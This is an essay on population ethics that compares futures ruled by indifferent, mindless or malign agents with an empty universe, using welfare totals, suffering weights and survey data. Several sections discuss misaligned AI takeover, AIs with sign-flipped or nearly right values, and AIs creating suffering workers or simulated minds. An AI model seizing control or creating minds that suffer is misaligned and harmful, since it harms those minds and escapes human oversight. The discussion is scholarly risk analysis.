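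The most modest claim is that the future has a lower expected value than an empty universe, even if happiness outweighs suffering in some possible futures. Knutsson thinks the expected value is lower, largely because the longer humanity continues, the greater the risk that it will produce something far worse than nothing, for instance through a tyrannical world government or an unstoppable AI. He would therefore try to make the future less bad instead of ensuring that humanity survives, and he rejects violence as a way of reaching an empty world.

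In a 1978 Swedish essay, which Knutsson translates, Lars Bergström thought it made little difference whether ten or a hundred completely happy generations came after us, but a considerable difference whether ten or a hundred unhappy ones did. A totalist would give the extra ninety generations equal importance in both cases, if the happy ones were as happy as the unhappy ones were unhappy. On Bergström's view, a happy future could still be better than an empty one, since the first ten happy generations might matter more than the next ninety.

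### Where a life starts to be good

A comparativist can define the neutral level of a life as the level at which living is as good for someone as never existing. A noncomparativist has to define it by what the life contains, for example an even balance of good and bad. Socrates suggests a practical test in a passage of Plato that Knutsson quotes. The test is to compare a night of dreamless sleep with your other days and nights. He thought even a great king would find few better than that night. People may rate dreamless sleep a little too highly in this test, because they also enjoy waking up rested.

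Raising the neutral level, like raising the critical level, lowers a world's value more when the world has more lives. If a neutral life in the running example is at 0.6 on the old scale, the Indifferent World falls from 500 to −100, which makes it worse than an empty universe, while the Prolonged Present falls only from 40 to 28.

Real lives are also hard to place above or below zero. Mogensen cites conflicting opinions about broiler chickens, of which the United States produced nearly 9 billion in 2007. Some people say the birds have the most wretched lives of all farm animals. Others note that they have ample food and water and that only 5% die before slaughter, and conclude that broiler farms do not cause suffering on a large scale. On the total view, these billions of lives count as negative under the first opinion and positive under the second.

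If a positive critical level is high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, most wild animals probably fall below it even if their lives are good for them, and the world would be better without nearly all of them. Some economists propose a lower critical level for species with less sense of their own past and future. But if ants have a critical level of zero, a large enough number of barely contented ants is better than any population of flourishing humans, which is another version of the Repugnant Conclusion.

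Gustafsson (2020), in *Population axiology and the possibility of a fourth category of absolute value*, argues that a life or an outcome may be neither good, bad nor neutral. Anything better than a neutral thing is good, anything worse is bad, and anything equally good is neutral, so anything incomparable with a neutral thing must belong to a fourth category, which he calls undistinguished. Unlike a neutral life, which the slightest improvement would make good, an undistinguished life might improve a little and stay undistinguished, so there can be a range of undistinguished levels between good lives and bad ones.

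To compare two worlds on this theory, we subtract a critical level from the welfare of each life and add up the results, then repeat this for every level in the undistinguished range. One world is better only if it has the higher total at every level. If one world has the higher total at some levels and the other does at others, they are incomparable. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 1. The empty universe has a total of zero at every level, and we need to check only the two ends of the range.

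| World | Critical level 0 | Critical level 1 | Compared with an empty universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolonged Present | 40 | 20 | Better |
| Indifferent World | 500 | −500 | Incomparable |
| Malign World | −1,900 | −2,900 | Worse |

The Indifferent World as a whole is then undistinguished, which may suit someone who can neither welcome it nor regret it. But if it had 6,000 lives at 0.5 instead of 1,000, its scores would run from 3,000 to −3,000, and it would no longer be better than the Malign World. In a correction to his paper, Gustafsson discusses a similar result for a population of short lives, and says that it shouldn't seem strange or repugnant if we accept that those lives are undistinguished. It still seems hard to accept that the larger Indifferent World is no better than the Malign World, since nobody in the larger Indifferent World has a bad life.

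### How emptiness and extinction can disagree

On averagism, past lives affect how a future compares with extinction, so a future can be better than an empty universe and still worse than extinction. A hundred future lives at a welfare of 0.5 are better than an empty universe, if we count the empty universe as zero. But if a hundred people have already lived at a welfare of 1, the new lives lower the average from 1 to 0.75, so extinction is better.

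The verdicts can also be reversed. If the past hundred people lived at −1 and the next hundred would live at −0.5, the future is worse than an empty universe, but it raises the average from −1 to −0.75. An averagist should then prefer that future to extinction, even though the hundred lives it adds aren't worth living.

All this depends on who else has ever lived. Tarsney and Thomas study the effect of a background population, which includes everyone whose life our choice leaves unchanged, such as past animals and distant aliens. If the background has *Z* lives with an average welfare of *c*, adding *n* lives with an average of *f* changes the overall average by

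*n*(*f* − *c*) / (*Z* + *n*).

When *Z* is much larger than *n*, the denominator is almost the same whatever we add, so only *n*(*f* − *c*) affects the ranking. A critical-level view with critical level *c* ranks futures by exactly this quantity. So an averagist, who seemed free to ignore the size of the future, has to treat it much as a critical-level theorist does. Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for several views that value equality.

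In the first example, a background of a million animals with a welfare of zero would reverse the result. The new people would raise the average from about 0.00010 to 0.00015, so their future would be better than extinction.

The real universe has a very large background population. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 10¹¹ mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that at least a tenth of them died each year. That comes to at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals, compared with about 10¹¹ past humans. If today's human population continued until the Earth became uninhabitable, it would add around 10¹⁷ people. A civilization that spread through space could be far larger, but most of the universe is out of our reach, and any inhabitants there might outnumber even that civilization.

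They also calculate how much an averagist should sacrifice to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. In their example, 10¹⁰ people are alive at a welfare of 1, another 10¹⁷ will live at a welfare of 2 if there is no catastrophe, the background average is 0, and the risk is 50%. The last column converts their results into the reduction in risk that would justify lowering everyone's welfare today by 2%.

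| Background population | Welfare per person worth giving up, per unit of risk | Cut in risk that justifies a 2% sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 in 100 |
| 10¹³ | 4,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 10²⁰ | 20 million | 1 in a billion |

With the largest background, averagism gives almost exactly the same answer as a critical-level view. The middle figure includes only past mammals, weighted by brain cells and lifespan, so even a strong preference for human lives doesn't make the background negligible.

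The size of the background population is much easier to estimate than its welfare. If it consists mainly of small animals that die young, its average welfare is probably close to zero and may be negative. If the average is negative, adding slightly bad lives could count as an improvement. If the background consists mainly of advanced alien civilizations, Tarsney and Thomas think the average could be anything. If it is very high, a future of good but ordinary lives would be worse than extinction, and adding more such lives would make that future even worse.

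An averagist could instead count only the part of the universe that she can still affect. The past would then not count, and the empty-universe and extinction baselines would give the same verdicts again. But Tarsney and Thomas show that two people who follow this rule can work against each other. The first must create either someone at welfare level 0, who will die before the second person chooses, or someone at −1, who will live afterwards. The second must then create either three people at 5 or one at 6. She picks the one at 6 if nobody else counts, but the three at 5 if she has to include the person at −1 in the average. The first wants her to create the three at 5, so he creates the person at −1. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

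## What an orderly world run by indifferent or malign agents contains

To compare a future with an empty universe, we need to know how many beings live in that future and how well they live. We can't infer either from good order. The rulers' aims are better evidence, though what everyone else gets can be very different from what the rulers want.

David Hume reasoned in the opposite direction, from a world's contents to the character of whoever made it. In Part XI of his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), the skeptic Philo lists four hypotheses about the causes of the universe: they are perfectly good, perfectly malicious, a mixture of good and malicious, or neither. He argues that because the world contains both good and bad, we can't use it to prove that its causes are purely one or the other. The laws of nature are also steady, and we would expect them to waver if good and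 malicious causes were fighting for control. Philo concludes that the causes most probably care about neither good nor bad.

Philo, then, takes order as evidence against divided rule, but not as evidence that the rulers are kind. He also thinks indifference would produce a mixture of joy and misery, so a visitor who found some happy workers in the Indifferent World should not conclude that anyone meant them to be happy.

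### Order with nobody to enjoy it

A welfarist ranks the Mindless World equal to an empty universe, however intricate its machinery. People who put knowledge and achievement on an objective list of goods can disagree in two ways. They can hold that knowledge makes life go better even for a being that never feels anything, in which case the machines have welfare, which an empty universe lacks. Or they can hold that knowledge and achievement have value without being good for anyone. Some perfectionists, who value the development of capacities such as reason for its own sake, might hold this second view.

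If machines in one mindless world proved new theorems while those in another arranged matter into trillions of identical squiggles, many people would prefer the world with the theorems. They may be imagining someone reading the proofs, though nobody ever will. The preference would probably weaken if the machines shredded each proof as soon as they finished it, which suggests that it depends partly on imagined readers.

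Nate Soares, the AI alignment researcher cited earlier, has more sympathy for mindless achievement. He imagines aliens with no inner life who nonetheless have a long history, a strange culture and interesting things to say. He finds it plausible that humanity would, on reflection, strongly prefer a universe with such aliens to an empty one. Part of the appeal, as he describes it, is that we could meet and trade with them, which can't happen in the Mindless World because no humans are left.

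Anyone who values order for its own sake also has to say how much suffering it can make up for. For the Malign World to rank above an empty universe on the total view, its order would have to be worth more than 1,900 units, or 47 times the value of the whole Prolonged Present.

### Intelligence without experience

Soares uses an imaginary time machine to argue that a system clever enough to run a civilization need not be conscious. The machine performs a random sequence of actions and checks whether the universe has filled up with paperclips. If not, it resets time and tries another sequence. In the history that survives, the machine seems to build factories, defend them and outwit its enemies, yet it never plans or learns anything.

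Nobody can build such a machine, so the example shows only that impressive results don't logically require experience. A real AI would have to get its results by modeling the world and perhaps itself, and people disagree about whether that can happen without experience. Soares thinks human consciousness depends on accidents of our evolution that AI training is unlikely to repeat. He gives about a 90% chance that fewer than 1% of hundreds of independently produced superintelligent AIs would be conscious. But he doesn't fully explain his model of consciousness, so this estimate is hard to check.

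He also explains that he expects almost no AIs to be conscious, but allows that he could be wrong about the whole matter. If he is wrong, the future might contain an enormous number of minds, so a small probability of consciousness can't justify leaving AI minds out of the inventory.

Even if the ruling AI feels nothing, its world may contain other beings that can feel. It might keep some humans alive, employ workers that can suffer, or run simulations detailed enough to contain conscious people.

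### Parallel, orthogonal and opposed aims

Brauner and Grosse-Holz classify future rulers by comparing what they want for the world with what we would want after long and careful reflection. Rulers with parallel aims value the same things we do. Rulers with orthogonal aims value things we are indifferent to and don't care about the things we value. Rulers with opposed aims value what we consider bad.

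Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect future agents' aims to be somewhere between parallel and orthogonal to ours. Descendants who cared about moral questions would have more time to think about them than we do, and perhaps machines that let them share another being's experiences. If our descendants stopped caring, or a misaligned AI took over, the future agents' aims might go in any direction. There are so many possible directions that an unrelated one is far more likely than the exact opposite of ours.

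We can represent each aim as a direction in a space with one dimension for every independent thing an agent might care about. The cosine of the angle between two aims is 1 if they are parallel, 0 if they are orthogonal and −1 if they are opposed. For a random direction in *n* dimensions, the cosine is typically about 1/√*n* in size, or 0.01 in a space of 10,000 dimensions. Close agreement with our aims is therefore as rare by chance as strong opposition to them, so any hope that future rulers will share our aims has to rest on their descent from us or on how we train them.

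Training could also produce an AI whose aims oppose ours. If an AI contained a full description of human values, a single misplaced minus sign could make it pursue their opposite. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, mention AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to avoid this by never giving an AI such a description. Reversing the AI's goals then wouldn't point it toward anything we would consider worse than death.

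Sotala and Gloor also worry about an AI whose values are nearly right, an outcome that Bostrom calls flawed realization. In Victorian London, some people opposed anesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "lascivious" dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. An AI that learned its values from history might give too much weight to a similar concern. Similarly, Soares argues that aliens who share some of our concerns are more likely than a paperclip maximizer to create things we love, but also things we hate.

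Human cruelty is another source of malign aims. Sotala and Gloor imagine a superintelligence that gives every living person a planet or a galaxy and makes no rules about what happens there. If one person in a million used a planet for torture, there would be about 8,000 such planets.

An agent might also create suffering to extort something from another agent who cares about that suffering. This danger should be smaller in an orderly world with a single ruler, who would have no rivals to threaten. But that also means no rival could stop a ruler who enjoyed cruelty.

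### The default welfare of sentient tools

Agents whose aims have nothing to do with others' welfare can still do enormous harm. The people who developed factory farming wanted cheap meat and had no wish to hurt animals. The effect of indifferent rulers on their sentient tools depends largely on the tools' default welfare, the level they have when nobody tries to change it.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the default welfare of evolved animals may be negative, because evolution may have made suffering more intense than pleasure. An animal that fails once to escape a predator loses every descendant it might have had, whereas one missed meal usually does it much less harm. Designed minds would not face this pressure. Everything we know about welfare comes from evolved animals, so we have little idea what the default would be for a designed mind.

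Sotala and Gloor suggest that a superintelligence that needed worker robots or software assistants might make them capable of pain. Evolution's use of pain suggests that it may be the simplest way to guide behavior, and a superintelligence would have no evolved empathy to hold it back. Such workers might also have very little joy. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson hypothesizes that negative emotions prompt specific responses, as fear prompts escape, while positive ones encourage play, which builds skills and friendships. A superintelligence that wanted obedient workers for fixed tasks might have little reason to give them positive emotions, since it would have little use for their friendships.

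Hume's Philo suggests that pleasure alone could motivate animals, since a thirsty animal could feel less pleasure instead of pain. Sotala and Gloor mention a modern version of this idea, the philosopher David Pearce's proposal for minds that run on "gradients of bliss". Such minds may be possible, but an indifferent ruler would make them only if they worked at least as well or needed fewer resources. The fact that animals evolved to feel pain isn't strong evidence about the resources such minds would need, because evolution could only modify existing animals, while an engineer can start from scratch.

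Economic pressures could produce either happy or unhappy minds. Bostrom warns that anxious or unhappy minds might be more productive than happy ones. The economist Robin Hanson expects digital copies of human workers to be generally happy, even though they would spend most of their time working. Sotala and Gloor reply that Hanson's optimism depends on happiness and productivity happening to coincide.

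They also discuss an argument from a writer named West, who describes people as "not evil, just lazy". Efficient machines reduced the demand for forced labor, and meat grown from cells could do the same to factory farms. If this pattern continued, rulers might replace their sentient tools with better ones that felt nothing, and the Indifferent World would gradually turn into the Mindless World. West admits that efficiency won't remove suffering everywhere. For example, someone who wants a realistic game may want characters with minds, and players today often kill thousands of characters each.

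Scientific simulations raise the same problem. A superintelligence might create conscious copies of people to study their psychology and delete them afterwards, or rerun the evolution of life on Earth with all its suffering. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of simulated minds "mindcrime".

Even a ruler who cared about welfare might use tools that suffer. Sotala and Gloor consider an AI that wants the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering and takes literally Bostrom's estimate that each second's delay in colonizing space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. Spending an hour redesigning its robots to feel no pain would lose 3.6 × 10¹⁷ potential lives, so the AI would use the robots that suffer.

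### How far a little concern goes

Rulers might care a little about others. In a discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, one commenter observes that humans care slightly about the preferences of even powerless others. The commenter still thinks an AI takeover has roughly a 50% chance of killing billions of people. But slight concern could be enough to determine how a ruler treats its tools. If two robot designs worked equally well but one suffered, a ruler with any concern would choose the one that didn't.

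Slight concern has much less effect when acting on it means giving something up. Most people who buy eggs would prefer the hens not to suffer, but many still buy the cheaper box. How the rulers treat sentient tools therefore depends on how much they care compared with what they would have to give up.

Trade might lead to good outcomes even when the agents in charge don't care about others. A reader of Soares's essay imagines people who control part of the universe making a deal with an AI that controls the rest. The people would build their computers in a shape the AI likes, and in return the AI would do its thinking in a way that fills its region with joyful conscious life. If the AI didn't care how it felt to think, it would give up almost nothing by agreeing. A malign ruler would demand far more, because it would be giving up something it wanted.

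### Minds made for bliss or agony

Rulers might also create minds specifically to have certain feelings. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that a mind designed for extreme bliss or agony would produce far more welfare, good or bad, than a mind designed to work would from the same resources. A few rulers who cared what minds feel might therefore affect total welfare more than a great many indifferent ones.

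Leaving aside the rulers' own welfare, a simple formula for the total is

*V* = *Td* + *e*(*B* − *M*)

where *T* is the amount of resources that go into sentient tools, and *d* is the tools' default welfare per unit of resources. *B* and *M* are the resources that go into bliss and agony, and *e* is the welfare, good or bad, that each unit of those produces.

Suppose *e* is 200 and rulers put 10,000 units of resources into tools with a default welfare of −0.1 per unit, 10 into bliss and 1 into agony. The tools contribute −1,000, the blissful minds 2,000 and the minds in agony −200. The total is 800, although the rulers spent only about a thousandth of their resources on bliss.

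| Variation | Tools | Bliss | Agony | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many rulers, a few with strong feelings about welfare | −1,000 | 2,000 | −200 | 800 |
| One ruler, wholly indifferent | −1,000 | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |
| As in the first row, but agony is ten times as intense | −1,000 | 2,000 | −2,000 | −1,000 |
| As in the first row, but simple bliss counts for a tenth | −1,000 | 200 | −200 | −1,000 |

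Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect something like the first row, because they think many more people want others to be happy than want them to suffer. They conclude that a future in which our descendants colonize space has positive expected value on most welfarist views, though not an overwhelming majority, and negative expected value only on views that focus quite strongly on suffering.

Their argument relies on some rulers wanting to create happy minds. Sotala and Gloor attribute a similar argument to Carl Shulman, who thinks even a weak bias toward benevolence could tip the balance. They add that the argument might fail if a single ruler without compassion prevented anyone from creating optimized happiness. The Indifferent World is much closer to the second row than the first, so the optimistic conclusion about human descendants doesn't apply to it.

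Critics of Brauner and Grosse-Holz doubt the first row even for human descendants. One of their arguments concerns people who think value is complex and a good life needs friendship, knowledge and much else besides pleasure. A bad life, though, seems to need only pain. The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks a world of intense but mindless pleasure may be good but not very good, while a world of intense physical pain is vastly worse than nothing. Someone who agrees will give simple bliss much less weight than simple agony, as in the last row. Rulers who shared that view could create happy lives that are more complex, but those would take more resources.

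The critics are also less confident that good intentions will dominate. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to reduce the suffering humans cause would have failed to predict factory farming, and digital minds may be even harder to sympathize with than chickens. In estimating how much existing suffering humanity might relieve, Brauner and Grosse-Holz guessed that future agents would spend forty times as much on doing good as on deliberate harm. The critics would allow ten times as much at most. With the rest of the estimate unchanged, about 45 of every 1,000 units of spending would then relieve suffering and 91 would cause it, which reverses the result.

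This reply is reasonable, but ten to one is as much a guess as forty to one. That estimate breaks even at twenty to one, and nobody has evidence that reliably distinguishes between ten, twenty and forty.

### Worse than nothing, or close to nothing?

Sotala and Gloor argue that a future under an AI with worthless goals could have negative value. Older writing about superintelligence mostly assumed that such a future would have no value, and treated human extinction as the worst case. They compare it to fates worse than death. In one study, most of the seriously ill hospital patients rated relying on a feeding tube, or being unable to get out of bed, as worse than death. As Sotala and Gloor point out, these patients were judging the conditions in advance, and people often adapt to conditions they dread. But some people choose euthanasia when it is legal, and it is hard to deny that a life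 of constant torture would be worse than none.

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. This is less far-fetched than it sounds, because so many minds could exist that only a tiny fraction would need to suffer. One estimate puts the number of minds a single star could support at 10²⁵. If one in a billion of them lived in hellish conditions, 10¹⁶ minds would be suffering, about 100,000 times the number of humans who have ever lived.

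Sotala and Gloor distinguish three outcomes:

- In an astronomical suffering outcome, part of the population suffers terribly, and that part alone accounts for far more suffering than Earth's whole history. Everyone else may be happy.
- In a net suffering outcome, lives filled mostly with suffering outnumber lives filled mostly with happiness at some point in time.
- In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the unhappy lives outnumber the happy ones over all the lives that will ever exist.

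The last two definitions count lives without weighing how good or bad each one is, so their results can differ from those of the total view. A world with 600 lives at −1 and 400 at +10 is a net suffering outcome, even though its total is 3,400. A world with 400 lives at −10 and 600 at +1 is not a net suffering outcome, even though its total is −3,400.

Forethought's near-zero score for a takeover by misaligned AI seems to conflict with all this. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, mainly examines how far a surviving civilization could fall short of the best. Scoring takeover at zero is a convenient simplification for that purpose, and it is accurate if the AI creates hardly any minds or if their joys and sufferings roughly cancel.

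Part of the disagreement also comes from scale. If the best feasible future spans billions of stars, a future with more suffering than Earth has ever had could still score close to zero, so both descriptions can be true of the same world. The descriptions conflict only if the AI would devote a large share of its resources to minds that suffer, and neither side can show how likely that is.

### AIs as the ones who benefit

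The sum so far leaves out the rulers' own welfare, which some people think could make an AI takeover good. If the ruling AIs are conscious and have desires, they mostly get what they want in an orderly world under their control. If desire theorists are right, this makes their lives go well, even if what they want is paperclips. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect powerful future agents to be well off because these agents will have good tools, look after themselves and cooperate. They have human descendants in mind, but most of their reasoning would apply just as well to AIs.

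The value of such a world depends heavily on how many rulers it has. If a single AI rules a galaxy of unfeeling machinery, the world contains only one life's welfare, which may not amount to much unless one mind can be vastly better off than a human. But if billions of conscious copies share the same goal and do all the work, the workers are also the rulers, and there may be no sentient tools at all. A thousand such lives at +2 each would be worth 2,000, four times the value of the Indifferent World.

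For hedonists, the value of a world run by a paperclip maximizer depends partly on how getting paperclips feels to it. A mind that always wants more might never be content. Soares adds that even a conscious ruler can turn galaxies into something worthless. He classifies aliens separately by whether they are conscious and whether they create something valuable, and guesses that the most common kind is unconscious but makes something we would find worthwhile.

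The critics of Brauner and Grosse-Holz think, very tentatively, that AIs with unaligned goals would cause slightly less suffering than humans if they colonized space. Someone can therefore think badly of AI rulers without thinking well of human ones. The argument for happy AIs still requires that the AIs be conscious, that they enjoy or at least benefit from what they do, and that their gains exceed whatever their tools suffer. It shows that an AI takeover could have positive value, but gives little reason to expect this.

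### Soares's seven grades of future

Soares sorts futures into seven classes that he developed with Rob Bensinger. Each class has a benchmark, and he compares whole futures for the part of the universe we could reach.

| Class | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the region with glorious, merely human civilizations |
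| Pretty Good | Less than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | Less than that, but no worse than an empty region, with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious Meh | The same, but with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty region, but short of the next class |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

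The scale's baseline changes from top to bottom. The top class is measured against the best possible future, the middle against the quality of life of today's happier people, and everything from Conscious Meh downward against an empty universe. On the total view, the Indifferent World is Conscious Meh, the Mindless World is Unconscious Meh and the Malign World is Weak Dystopia.

Soares is much more hopeful about people than about misaligned AI. If humans somehow never built superintelligence and no aliens interfered, his odds come to about an 82% chance of at least a Weak Utopia and a 1% chance of a Weak Dystopia. If aliens or their AIs might take over, the chance of at least a Weak Utopia drops to about 18%, and Unconscious Meh becomes the most likely class at 42%. For a misaligned AI, he favors Unconscious Meh over Conscious Meh by nine to one.

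One respondent, surprised by this confidence, gave a misaligned AI a 10% chance of leading to Conscious Meh, 60% to Unconscious Meh and 30% to Weak Dystopia. The last two figures would have been nearly equal if the respondent had not allowed for other people's opinions. The respondent's main reason was that developers often train AIs on goals with some human meaning, such as predicting what people will do. An AI that pursued such a goal to extremes might fill its world with something resembling people, without caring what happened to them. Soares thinks the most likely result is a wasteland of molecular squiggles, with nobody in it to suffer.

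Soares and the respondent use the same names for their futures, but Weak Dystopia covers everything from slightly worse than emptiness to just short of the worst thing possible, so their percentages alone can't give an expected value. If the three classes take the values of the matching worlds in the running example, the expected value of a misaligned AI is 0.1 × 500 = 50 on Soares's odds and 50 − 0.3 × 1,900 = −520 on the respondent's. Moving less than 3 percentage points of Soares's probability from Unconscious Meh to Weak Dystopia would make his expected value negative.

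## Whether such a world is worse than no life at all

On the total view, the Indifferent World is 500 units better than an empty universe. This assumes that one unit of happiness makes up for one unit of suffering. Many people would demand more happiness than that, and some think no amount would be enough.

### Break-even weights

Suppose it takes *w* units of happiness to make up for one unit of suffering, where *w* is the suffering weight. A future's value is then

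*V* = *H* − *wS*.

The weight *w* is 1 on the total view and higher on the milder suffering-focused views. A future is as good as an empty universe when *H* equals *wS*, so its break-even weight is *H*/*S*. Anyone who gives suffering more weight than that should think the future worse than an empty universe.

| World | Break-even weight | Value if *w* = 1 | Value if *w* = 2.5 | Value if *w* = 4 |
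|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolonged Present | 60/20 = 3 | 40 | 10 | −20 |
| Indifferent World | 1,000/500 = 2 | 500 | −250 | −1,000 |
| Malign World | 100/2,000 = 0.05 | −1,900 | −4,900 | −7,900 |

A world's size does not affect its break-even weight. Doubling the Indifferent World would leave that weight at 2, but someone with a weight of 2.5 would judge the doubled world to be twice as bad.

To compare two populated worlds, we need the differences between them. The Indifferent World has 940 more units of happiness than the Prolonged Present and 480 more units of suffering, so it is the better of the two only if *w* is below 940/480, or about 1.96. That gives four bands:

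| Suffering weight | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.96 | Indifferent World | Prolonged Present | Emptiness |
| 1.96 to 2 | Prolonged Present | Indifferent World | Emptiness |
| 2 to 3 | Prolonged Present | Emptiness | Indifferent World |
| Above 3 | Emptiness | Prolonged Present | Indifferent World |

Two people who give suffering weights of 1.9 and 2.1 nearly agree about how much it matters, but the first ranks the Indifferent World at the top and the second ranks it at the bottom. Small factual errors can also change the ranking. If the sentient tools had a slightly lower default welfare, so that the world contained 550 units of suffering instead of 500, its break-even weight would fall to 1.82 and both people would think it worse than nothing.

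The Malign World is much easier to judge. Someone would prefer it to an empty universe only if they thought one unit of happiness made up for more than twenty units of suffering. Anyone who gives suffering a weight of 1 or more will judge it worse than emptiness, and Mogensen knows of nobody who treats promoting happiness as fundamentally more important than relieving suffering. The Malign World also has less happiness and more suffering than the Indifferent World. If human extinction would leave the Malign World behind, then the Indifferent World is better than extinction at every weight, even when the Indifferent World is worse than nothing.

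The ratio of 3 for the Prolonged Present is invented, and nobody knows the real one. In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding doubts that happiness surveys show how good people's lives are, and cites a pilot study by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. Students' phones vibrated at random times, and the students then said whether they would relive the experience they had just had. On average, they said no 72% of the time. But people might refuse to relive a moment because it was merely dull, and Metzinger admits that the data don't count as significant.

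### The weights people use

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments, with 5,776 participants, on how ordinary people judge populations. In the first, people imagined a world of 1,000 inhabitants, some always extremely happy, as if falling in love, and the rest always suffering as if they were being tortured. On average, participants said about 76% of the inhabitants would have to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its nonexistence, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. Other participants imagined that everyone in the world experienced both states, and said the happy state would have to fill about 75% of each life.

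A totalist could give the same answer if she thought that torture feels three times as bad as falling in love feels good. So in a later experiment, Caviola and colleagues described the good and bad feelings as mild and exactly equal in intensity, so that an hour of one followed by an hour of the other would be neutral overall for the person. The average answer fell to about 62%. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants said either 50% or 51%, as a totalist would.

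Dividing the happy share by the unhappy share gives a rough suffering weight, which we can apply to the running example.

| What participants compared | Average share of happy people | Implied *w* | Prolonged Present | Indifferent World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling in love and torture | 75.6% | 3.1 | −2 | −551 |
| Extreme happiness and extreme suffering, on a scale from −100 to +100 | 72.0% | 2.6 | 8 | −288 |
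| Mild happiness and mild suffering, on the same scale | 64.6% | 1.8 | 24 | 89 |
| Mild feelings, explicitly of equal intensity | 61.8% | 1.6 | 28 | 190 |

Both worlds are worse than nothing under the first average, and the Indifferent World is the best of the three under the last. The last average is the better guide to the moral weight of suffering because only it rules out a difference in intensity. But it covers only mild feelings, and people might well give torture extra weight even if they could imagine an equally intense happiness.

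No single weight on suffering fits the other answers. On the scale from −100 to +100, a mildly happy person is at +1 and an extremely unhappy one at −100. A totalist would therefore want more than a hundred mildly happy people for each person in extreme misery, which is over 99% of the population. The average answer was 82%, which implies a suffering weight of about 0.05. When the happiness was extreme and the suffering mild, the average was 62%, which implies a weight of about 160. Participants seem to have compared the numbers of happy and unhappy people and then adjusted a little for intensity, instead of multiplying number by intensity.

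People also answer differently when they think about adding someone. In another experiment, 157 participants rated the addition of one person to a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), where 4 meant equally good. Adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08. The two effects are almost the same size, although Caviola and colleagues had expected the unhappy person to count for more. The result is evidence that most people don't share the procreation asymmetry, according to which adding a happy person is neutral.

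People seem to demand far more happiness in exchange for suffering when they imagine bringing the result about themselves. In a pilot study by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, fourteen people could press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and ten other people a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All fourteen refused, and all but one said no number of beneficiaries would change their minds. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, another survey by Caviola and colleagues asked when people would press a button to create a new world. On average, they wanted about a hundred happy people for each unhappy one. Part of the gap between 100 to 1 and 3 to 1 may reflect a reluctance to be responsible for someone's misery rather than a view about which world is better.

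Participants judged it good to add miserable people to an even more miserable world, because this raised the average. Mogensen, who took part in the research, says they did so even when the added people's lives were close to the worst suffering imaginable. When the question was abstract, participants rated the same kind of addition slightly worse than neutral on average. David Reinstein, who summarized two expert evaluations of the research, calls it a strong start that needs follow-up. The research suggests that most people give suffering somewhat more weight than happiness and that few count only suffering. The answers vary too much with the wording to be a basis for choosing a band in the running example.

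### Subtracting something for every life

A critical level can make the Indifferent World worse than nothing without giving suffering any extra weight. If we subtract *c* for each of the *N* lives in a future, its value becomes

*V* = *H* − *wS* − *cN*.

With *w* and *c* both at 1, this gives the earlier totals of 20 for the Prolonged Present and −500 for the Indifferent World. The break-even weight becomes (*H* − *cN*)/*S*, which is 2 for the Prolonged Present and 0 for the Indifferent World, so any positive weight on suffering makes the Indifferent World worse than nothing.

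A critical-level theorist and a suffering-focused one can therefore both reject the Indifferent World at these settings, for different reasons. If its rulers removed all suffering, leaving a thousand lives of faint contentment worth 0.5 each, the world would be better than nothing on any suffering-focused view that gives happiness some value. With a critical level of 1, it would still be worth −500.

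Some philosophers accept a positive critical level because they value long, unified lives. A positive critical level makes one life at 10 better than two lives at 5. This matters for digital workers because Robin Hanson expects an economy of copied minds to rely on "spurs", copies that exist for minutes or hours to do a single task. If one worker's life is worth 10, dividing the same experiences among a hundred spurs leaves total welfare at 10. But with a critical level of 1, the single worker adds 9 to the value of the world, while the hundred spurs subtract 90. Mogensen concludes that Hanson's future looks like a moral catastrophe on such a view, even if total utilitarians would consider it very good. It seems strange, though, that dividing pleasant experiences among more minds could turn a good world into a catastrophe when none of those minds suffers.

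### Can mild happiness make up for torture?

The total view has its own problem with the Malign World. Suppose that 200,000 beings on a distant planet feel only faint contentment, and each of their lives is worth 0.01. Together they add 2,000 units, which brings the combined value of the planet and the Malign World to 100. On the total view, a universe with both is therefore better than an empty one. Yet the planet does not reduce anyone's suffering in the Malign World, and the victims there may never learn that it exists.

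Raising the suffering weight only increases the number of faintly contented lives needed to compensate. With a weight of 100, the Malign World is worth −199,900, and 20 million such lives are enough to make up for it. Whatever finite weight we choose, enough of these lives will outweigh any amount of torture.

One way to avoid this is to give extreme suffering lexical priority, which means comparing worlds by their extreme suffering first and using everything else only to break ties. The running example doesn't settle how the Indifferent World ranks on a lexical view, because the figure of 500 units doesn't show how bad the worst suffering is. If each of the thousand tools has half a unit of boredom, the lexical view may give no grounds for objection. If one tool is in agony, the world is worse than nothing on this view, whatever else it contains. But today's world also contains people in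 agony, so anyone who rejects the Indifferent World on this ground must also reject the Prolonged Present.

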